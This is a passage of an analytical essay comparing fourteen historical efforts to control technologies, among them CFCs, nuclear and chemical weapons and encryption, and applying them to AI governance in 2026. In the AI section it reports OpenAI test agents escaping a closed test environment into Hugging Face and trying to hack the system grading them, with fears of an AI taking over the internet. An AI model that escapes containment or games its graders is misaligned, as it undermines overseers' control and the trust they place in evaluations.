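An old exemption is also slowing the recovery. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues' *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). More has escaped than they expected, and feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions could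 delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The treaty's members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

### The secret production of CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11, a gas for blowing foam, eight years after the last deadline. They worked this out from a simple balance. CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down at about 2 per cent a year, so yearly emissions are roughly

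$$E = \frac{M}{\tau} - D$$

where $M$ is the amount in the air, $\tau$ is its average lifetime of about 50 years, and $D$ is how much $M$ fell that year. After 2012 the amount fell only about half as fast as before. Old foam could not easily account for the change, and the team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter.

The global balance could not show where the gas came from. The Environmental Investigation Agency soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 a team of scientists used frequent measurements from Gosan, in South Korea, and Hateruma, a Japanese island, where CFC-11 levels jumped when the wind blew from certain directions. They used weather models to trace that air backwards, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain the readings. Emissions from eastern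 China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and no station was well placed to locate the rest.

China increased its inspections and reported finding some illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. Some of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out for years. Montzka said that nobody knew how much gas the foam held, but that a large amount could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years (South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*).

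Air monitoring avoided the main difficulty of inspection under arms treaties. The scientists did not need to enter China, and their samples revealed nothing about its military. Such monitoring is close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's theory, where checks expose cheating and little else. But scientists took about five years to notice the violation, and monitoring is still sparse. In November 2026 members again failed to agree on arrangements for new stations in poorly covered regions. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because measured emissions do not match what countries report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

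### How far the case applies to other technologies

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments replaced the ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigeration, so nobody had to give up refrigeration itself, and demand for cooling is still growing. Electricity has no similar replacement, so the protocol is not evidence that governments could withdraw a general-purpose technology.

But CFCs looked harder to replace in 1986 than they do now. Electronics firms had considered them essential for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years they switched to water-based cleaners or to methods that made cleaning unnecessary. The deadlines gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Still, the risk governments took was limited, because chemists already knew of several promising substitutes and the main doubts were about cost and time.

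Barrett's reasoning about trade applies wherever treaty members control something that outsiders want and can keep it from them. It does not depend on substitutes, though substitutes make the sacrifice smaller. Air monitoring is harder to apply to other technologies, because a secret CFC factory leaks a gas that has almost no natural source, and few other technologies can be detected from hundreds of miles away.

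## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares fourteen attempts at control. Several entries are judgements, especially for the Ottoman press, where historians disagree about whether the state held printing back. The last column describes what happened under each control, though these outcomes often had other causes too.

| Case | Who had it when control began | Kind of control | Chokepoint | Verification | Substitutes | Result |
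|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | One government | International control | Uranium ore | International ownership and inspection, never tried | None for the bomb; coal and oil for power | No agreement; Soviet test in 1949 |
| Nuclear weapons since 1968 | Five states | Ban for most states, plus denial | Enriched uranium and plutonium | IAEA inspections | Protection by a nuclear ally | Nine nuclear states, large arsenals |
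| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Armies and many villages | Regulated adoption | Gunsmiths | Licences, enforced by neighbours | Swords and bows; little need in peacetime | Guns stayed common, mostly for farming and ceremony |
| Turkish printing, from 1727 | Nobody | Licence that excluded religious books | Very few presses | Scholars checked texts | Scribes | Exclusion lasted 75 years |
| Machine-breaking in England | Many mill owners and farmers | Attempted ban by rioters | None | Machines were easy to find | Hand labour | Local delays |
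| British machinery exports | Many British firms, few foreign ones | Denial | Skilled workers | Customs checks and oaths | Foreign copies | Some delay, repeal by 1843 |
| Steamboat boilers, 1852 | Many boat owners | Regulated adoption | None | Yearly tests | Safer boilers | Fewer explosions |
| Chemical weapons | Several armies, with ingredients throughout industry | Ban on use, later on possession | Weak | None until 1997, then inspections | Other weapons | Declared stocks destroyed; several violations |
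| Biological weapons, 1972 | A few states | Ban | None | None | Nuclear weapons | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | A few laboratories | Voluntary pause, then regulated adoption | Public research money | Funders and colleagues | Few, but the pause was short | Pause held; rules later relaxed |
| Heritable embryo editing | Many laboratories and clinics | National bans | Fertility clinics | Medical regulators | Other ways to avoid some diseases | One known experiment, three children |
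| Mirror life | Nobody | Refusal to fund | Funders | Reports by grant holders | Mirror molecules made without an organism | Not built so far |
| Encryption, 1990s | Many programmers and firms | Denial | American software companies | Export reviews | Foreign products | Some delay, then most controls dropped |
| CFCs, 1987 | Users everywhere, few makers | Phased ban on production | Chemical plants | Trade records, later air samples | Good | Almost complete rollback |

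How much the parties had to give up is a better guide to the result than how many people had the technology at the start. International control of atomic energy failed even though a single government owned almost the whole industry, while the CFC ban succeeded even though households all over the world had the product. The 1946 plans required two hostile governments to risk their security, but the Montreal Protocol mostly required manufacturers to switch to different gases.

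Attempts to deny a technology to other countries have the weakest record. Britain gave up most of its export controls on machinery, and the United States most of its controls on encryption, once foreigners could make the goods themselves. Nuclear suppliers have done better because few countries can enrich uranium, though Pakistan evaded their controls.

### The argument that control is unrealistic

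Many people see the successes in the table as delays or lucky exceptions. They think that if a technology is useful and many people can build it, somebody eventually will, whatever everyone else has agreed.

Simple arithmetic makes this persuasive. Suppose $n$ groups could build something, and each has a chance $p$ of doing so in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody has built it after $T$ years is

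$$(1-p)^{nT}$$

If one group has a 1 per cent chance each year of building the technology, there is a 61 per cent chance that it will remain unbuilt for 50 years. With ten such groups, that chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

The argument can go wrong because each group's yearly chance can change. In this invented example, cutting it to 0.1 per cent would cancel out the increase from one group to ten, and laws, inspections and lost funding can all reduce it. Groups also influence each other's decisions. Argentina and Brazil each found it easier to give up on a bomb because the other did too. The amount of harm one builder can do matters as well. He Jiankui broke a broad consensus on embryo editing, and three children were born as a result, but a single laboratory that released a mirror bacterium could cause a global disaster.

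In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one, they will reach it by another route, or general progress will make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard to develop even with endless effort, or if people are able to develop it but never do.

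The conjecture leaves more room for control than it seems to. It has no deadline, so a delay of three centuries would be consistent with it. It is about capabilities rather than particular products, so the end of CFCs is not evidence against it, since people still have refrigerators. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it, and that the effects of new technologies may depend on the order in which they arrive. A government that wants ten more years to prepare for a technology, or wants nobody to use a weapon, could accept the conjecture and still have good reason to act.

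Competition between states makes delay harder. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas describes the usual reasoning, which he thinks is too pessimistic. Governments are tempted to accept a powerful technology's risks for its military and economic advantages, and a government that holds back may give the lead to a less scrupulous rival. A joint agreement would avoid this, but governments would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce it. Mechanize, an AI company, goes further, claiming that "We do not control our technological trajectory", according to a rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute, which replies that societies have steered technology before.

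The argument from competition fits Stalin's crash programme well, as it does the behaviour of the five recognised nuclear powers, none of which has given up its weapons. It fits less well with the many governments that started work on a bomb and stopped, although some of them could rely on an ally's weapons. It explains little about poison gas, which the major powers gave up because they had better weapons. Competition seems hardest to restrain when a technology gives a decisive advantage over a rival and has no substitute. Nuclear weapons are the only clear example of this in the table.

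### Surveys of restraint

Maas listed about 160 candidate cases to find out how often people have held back from a technology. He also rated the strength of the restraint in each case, though he calls the ratings subjective. His published examples are very mixed. Weavers went without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, for about five thousand years until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, but communications satellites soon did that job better. Conflicts of interest among officials ended work on French hovertrains, and cost as well as danger ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

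Maas acknowledges this variety in Verfassungsblog. He writes that some projects ended because people thought they would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else, and that others ended because of political instability or bureaucratic infighting. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. The dropped nuclear weapons programmes are the strongest group on his list, because governments had wanted the weapon and several could have built it.

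Some of the other cases are weaker than they first appear. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to cause rain. The military programme stopped in 1972, five years before governments signed a treaty against such methods, although Maas credits treaties with ending it. Zahar Koretsky, whose research is described by Maastricht University (2019), gives more weight to the public outcry when people learned of the wartime use, after which Washington cut most of its funding for weather control. Small-scale cloud seeding against drought continued, so people gave up a military use and a large federal programme but not the technology itself.

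AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others, which excludes projects that were simply too expensive. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work, then picked promising ones to study. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that they have investigated.

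| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local opposition that became national |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards have more reason to fear harming volunteers than causing delay |

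CFCs, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, appear on the same page as plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

The trials are probably the clearest of the three cases, because researchers knew how to run them and review boards had the power to refuse them. The geoengineering estimate depends on the technology working at scale, and nobody can know whether it does without the experiments that opponents have discouraged.

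Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to tell whether deliberate restraint or cost held a technology back. In 1973 American officials expected it to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. If so, regulation contributed to some of the cancellations that companies made because of cost. But cheap coal and gas and slower growth in demand also mattered, and France built most of its reactors in the same period.

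Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a longer list of valuable technologies that she guesses have been slowed by worries about safety or ethics. Recombinant DNA is on the list, but biologists paused the research for only seven months and soon had a thriving industry. A better example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

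Grace also questions how strong economic incentives are. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. The delay is good evidence that useful technologies are not developed automatically. But nobody was trying to stop penicillin, so the case also shows that a delay is not always a sign of restraint.

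In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from his own survey, arguing that bans on technologies are rare, hard to enforce and increasingly short. But his chart includes only bans that have ended, which alone could make bans appear to be getting shorter. In a chart drawn in 2000, a ban that began in 1600 could have lasted 300 years, but one that began in 1975 could have lasted at most 25. The ban on biological weapons would not appear because it is still in force after half a century. Kelly and Maas also both count a gun ban in Tokugawa Japan, which Kelly says lasted a century and Maas says lasted 250 years. This case is doubtful because the shoguns licensed guns and farmers kept them.

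### How civilian uses complicate inspection

Surveys of this kind can show that people sometimes hold back, but not why governments can agree to limit one weapon and not another. Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. How easily outsiders can tell the uses apart depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. Use tends to spread as a technology gets cheaper.

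Governments can often allow close inspection of a narrowly used technology, or monitor one from outside if its military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart. Neither approach works when a technology is widespread and those uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology in it.

Long-range rockets became easier to control once military and space rockets could be told apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could distinguish them from a distance, so the United States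 stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles.

Satellites became harder to control over time. In the 1960s they were few and fairly easy to identify. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies relied on satellites for many kinds of work, as shipping companies soon did too. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first round stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979. General hostility therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. But by the mid-1980s the Reagan administration wanted missile defences in space, which a ban might have restricted, so its complaints about verification may have partly served to protect those plans.

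The theory directly covers only four of the fourteen cases in the table. Vaynman and Volpe excluded encryption and manufacturing methods, CFCs are not weapons, and the shoguns did not need a rival government's consent to license guns. Three of the four fit well:

- Nuclear material for power and for bombs looks alike, but inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no concern about wider military ones.
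- Chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but the chemical industry is everywhere. Companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.
- Biological weapons are in the dead zone, and their treaty has no inspectors.

The 1946 plans give the theory less support. Atomic energy has the same scores for 1946 as for 1968, yet the 1946 talks failed and the later ones produced a treaty. This does not refute Vaynman and Volpe, who do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome, but a theory that allows both results gets little support from either. The theory also seems to understate the danger of inspection in 1946, when just learning where Soviet plants were would have helped American bombers.

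CFCs suggest another qualification, that how easily outsiders can spot a violation depends partly on the rule governments write. A legal molecule of CFC-11 is identical to an illegal one, and the chemical was in products everywhere, so by analogy it should have been in the dead zone. But once the treaty ended nearly all production, nobody had to sort good uses from bad, because almost any new source was suspicious. The Lilienthal board had hoped for the same effect by making every independent uranium mine illegal. A simple, complete ban is easier to check than a limit with many exceptions, though it requires governments to give up more. They could accept that for CFCs because substitutes existed and no country's security was at stake.

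### Control after a technology becomes widely available

Governments can still control a widely used technology if only a few companies make it. They got rid of CFCs by closing factories, and users switched as their old refrigerators wore out. With encryption software, every user could make perfect copies, so there was no small group of suppliers to restrict.

AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along* that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. New technologies tend to come from a few places with unusual amounts of money and skill, and when regulation stifles work in one of these places, it often does not move elsewhere. Once the technology exists, other countries can see its benefits and copy its designs. This is plausible, and mirror life will be a good test of it. But acting early was not enough in 1946, and governments succeeded with CFCs despite acting late. What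 governments can control after a technology spreads depends on whether they target knowledge, equipment, materials or use.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to control. The physics of the bomb, the methods for joining DNA and the source code of PGP all became public, and no government could make them secret again. Maas's essay *Technically Lost* looks for past technologies that people lost completely and never recovered or matched. Its final list has only one entry, the Electronium, an early machine that composed music.

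Practical skill is easier to lose. In the same essay Maas describes Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. Production stopped, the method was forgotten by the late 1980s, and engineers had to work it out again in the early 2000s. In 2013 NASA had to redesign much of the F-1 moon rocket engine even though it still had the blueprints, because the original builders had made each engine by hand and left many details unrecorded. Maas notes that such skills can fade in little more than a decade.

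Britain's export bans had only a slight effect, and they had it because the skills involved were hard to pass on. Encryption software removed that obstacle, because people could run PGP without understanding the mathematics. Governments also cannot count on skills being lost while a technology is widespread, since skills fade only when nearly everyone stops practising them. Even lost skills can be recovered, as when the United States relearned how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, once it was willing to pay.

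Equipment is easier to control when it is large, rare or hard to make. Governments could find CFC factories and the early enrichment plants, and the sultan could supervise a handful of presses. This advantage can disappear, as it did when centrifuges made enrichment plants easier to hide and when village gunsmiths took over some of the trade that the shoguns had tried to concentrate in a few towns. Governments never had a practical way to control encryption by restricting ordinary computers.

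Restricting materials has been governments' most lasting way to control nuclear weapons. A student can learn how a bomb works but cannot easily obtain 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Governments cannot restrict chlorine in the same way because water companies need tonnes of it, and encryption requires no special material. Restricting a scarce material controls a technology only if people cannot make the material secretly or build the technology without it.

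Rules on how a technology may be used have lasted even when many people had it. Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns under rules that limited their use, and the number of steamboats grew while inspectors tested their boilers. Armies in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other in Europe. These users were mostly visible and had something to lose, such as a licence, a boat or safety from retaliation. By contrast, criminals who encrypt files are harder to see, and Assad's government thought it would gain more from using gas than it would lose.

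Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might limit behaviour instead of possession when a technology falls in the dead zone. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. This delay may be tolerable for a technology whose misuse harms a few people at a time, but limiting behaviour would be a very poor way to control mirror bacteria.

When a technology is widely available, attempts to deny it to others are weakened most, because a government cannot withhold something that others can already make. Rules on use are affected much less, and a ban may be possible if production still depends on a few plants or a scarce material.

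### What fourteen cases can support

One sound counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, even if the case is not typical. The phase-out of CFCs shows that a product can be withdrawn after it has spread around the world. The failed 1946 talks show that control can be hard even while only one government has a technology. The restraint over gas in the Second World War shows that a ban can hold for a time without inspectors.

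The cases cannot show how often control works. Famous episodes are more likely than obscure ones to appear in both the table and the surveys. AI Impacts looked specifically for temptations that people had resisted, so its list doesn't count the ones they gave in to. Calculating a success rate would require a list of technologies that people tried to control, chosen without regard to the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe come closest to such a list because they tried to include every modern weapon technology, but their results apply only to weapons.

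There are also too few cases to separate one cause from another. The table has five columns between each case's name and its result. Even if each column had only two possible entries, they could combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways, more than twice the number of cases. CFCs had few makers, good substitutes and a fairly easy method of verification, so the Montreal Protocol's success does not show which of these were necessary. The cases influenced one another, too. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar, helped call for caution over embryo editing forty years later.

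The record is also short. AI Impacts notes that most of its evidence for worldwide pauses covers about 50 years. A pause of that length may be enough for a government that wants time to prepare, but the record cannot be used to test Bostrom's conjecture, because someone may still build the technologies that don't exist today.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns general-purpose technologies. Steam power is the clearest example in the table, and no government seriously tried to stop it. Its history is good evidence that governments can make such a technology safer while it spreads. These cases don't show whether governments could stop one, but there is strong reason to doubt it because so many people would lose out.

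## What the cases do and do not show about artificial intelligence

In September 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies called for slower progress in their own field. No maker of steam engines asked for help in slowing that technology's progress. AI already looks like a general-purpose technology because people use it in much of the economy, it keeps improving, and it helps produce further inventions, including better AI.

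### The call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was a test that went wrong at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke out of a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

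He proposed three steps:

- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

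Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can show this, so he expects a great deal from even one or two extra years of safety research. People might escape Collingridge's dilemma this way, by slowing a technology once its dangers can be studied but before it can do the most harm. This works only if there is enough time between those two points, and nobody knows how much there is.

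Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed with Amodei. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the automation of AI development. Like the biologists of 1974, they wanted limits on their own work. But many of those biologists depended on public money, while AI companies raise their own, so no public funder can hold them to a promise.

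### Refusals from Washington and Beijing

Two days after the essay, President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China.

The Chinese government was equally unreceptive. A Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state security minister wrote that some countries were using national security as a pretext to keep advanced technology from others, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

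These suspicions had some basis. Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and supported restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argued that the lead would give democracies room to slow down. It might, but a rival has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind, as the Soviet reaction to Baruch's plan showed.

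The two governments did agree on smaller steps. At a summit in Washington in late September, they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump still said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the leaders met again in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits what either country may build, so it is closer to the hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to an arms treaty.

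At home, Trump preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team and an outside auditor check its controls, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

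The steamboat law of 1838, which also relied on inspectors paid by the owners, is a discouraging precedent for this arrangement. The AI auditors may do better if they can publish what they find, or if Congress later turns the accord into law.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. It said that the pause had a "real competitive cost"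 and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

The proposal is close to the moving speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, and it needs some of the same conditions. Somebody has to be able to measure a model's capability, and companies must not be able to ignore the cap. As a measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

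$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

A limit based only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would leave a gap. After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks, a method called reinforcement learning. This could make the model much more capable without making it much better at predicting text. In 1915, Germany used a similar gap in the Hague declaration by releasing gas from cylinders instead of shells.

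Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wanted a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow the most advanced work. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that even its own standards are "woefully inadequate".

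### How scholars use the precedents

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that much of this work does not depend on AI being very similar to the bomb. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival states could threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure if either tried to dominate through superintelligence. Others look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from 1946 that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. A few researchers revive the idea of international ownership, arguing that governments once took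 it seriously.

Hatz makes a good case that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. But her sample probably makes comparing AI with nuclear technology look more useful than it is, because she left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. People who thought the nuclear precedent useless had little reason to study it in that depth.

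In a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compares AI with four technologies and concludes that the best model for governing AI depends on how it develops.

| What AI turns out to be like | Most suitable model |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Very dangerous but widely accessible | Genetic engineering |
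| Of little danger | The internet |

He advises caution about the fourth model, encryption. His scheme is helpful because different AI systems can belong in different rows. The middle row is the most worrying, since rules on genetic engineering worked best in laboratories that depended on public money, and He Jiankui evaded them.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The Manhattan Project is an odd model for controlling a technology, since it aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison, which is that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone and the head of an AI company can make a momentous decision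 to release a model. But the harm from a release would come later, from people who misuse the model. She also quotes two experts in *Foreign Affairs*, who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool that people can improve. These critics are right about released models, but their point applies less to models that companies keep to themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got out during a test.

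Other people prefer a cooperative model, such as the physics laboratory CERN or the Human Genome Project. Publicly funded scientists in six countries sequenced human DNA for the genome project between 1990 and 2003. They agreed in 1996 to publish new sequences within a day, and American funders set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets for ethical, legal and social questions. The project is a good precedent for sharing benefits but a poor one for restraint, because the public scientists sped up when a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

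### How AI differs from atomic energy

In 1946 the American government owned almost every plant that could make bomb material, whereas private companies build the most capable AI. This may make control easier in one respect, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without a foreign government's consent. OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and DuPont had a similar reason to welcome a common deadline for CFCs. But DuPont had substitutes to sell, while a company that holds back an AI model may have no comparable product to sell instead.

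AI is also much more valuable to the economy than atomic energy was in 1946, so slowing it would delay real benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Still, slowing AI requires much less sacrifice than rolling it back, because people would keep the AI they already use and only wait longer for some improvements. Users would probably resist a slowdown less than a ban on existing products, though investors who have paid for new data centres might resist both equally.

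Copying is a bigger problem. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors can look for the gap in the operator's accounts, but copying an AI model leaves no gap because the original stays where it was. Secrecy about methods may not last either. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects that AI rivals would stay close behind even if the leader's security were equally tight, which would leave the leader little time for safety research.

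Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, and AI has produced no comparable disaster. Amodei sees the Hugging Face incident as a serious warning, while Trump told the head of Nvidia that talk of AI taking over was a hoax. Governments have sometimes acted before the evidence was complete, as they did on ozone, but substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals had made acting early fairly low-risk.

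Verification may be the hardest difference to overcome. A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or serve ordinary customers, and a military model may look just like a civilian one. This puts AI close to what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. In a 2023 study that Hatz covers, he argues that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

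### Chips as a chokepoint

Companies train their most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. In this respect chips are a narrower chokepoint than uranium ore, which many countries have. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand.

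The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China has responded by developing its own. Denying a country a technology usually has this effect. China's response may also make later cooperation harder, because each Chinese chip factory reduces the number of chips that an agreement among Western suppliers could control. A proposal called Chips for Peace, modelled on Atoms for Peace, would offer members a share of AI's benefits and restrict supplies to non-members. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined payments with trade limits. Hatz notes the objection that such a club could entrench a divide between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear rules did.

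The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training that used more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor smaller runs above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. For comparison, outside analysts estimate that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

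The limit of 16 chips looks extremely low, but simple arithmetic explains it. Suppose each chip manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second.

| Chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to reach $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A developer secretly using 16 chips would need five years to reach the amount of computing that MIRI would ban, while one using 1,000 chips would need a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find quite small clusters to enforce MIRI's limit, but a limit of $10^{26}$ operations would let them concentrate on very large ones.

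Better methods would weaken either limit. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, which is close to one estimate of the recent rate for language models, training that now takes $10^{26}$ operations would take about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ after four years. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, but compliance with that ban would be far harder to verify than the number of chips. MIRI concedes in its draft that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

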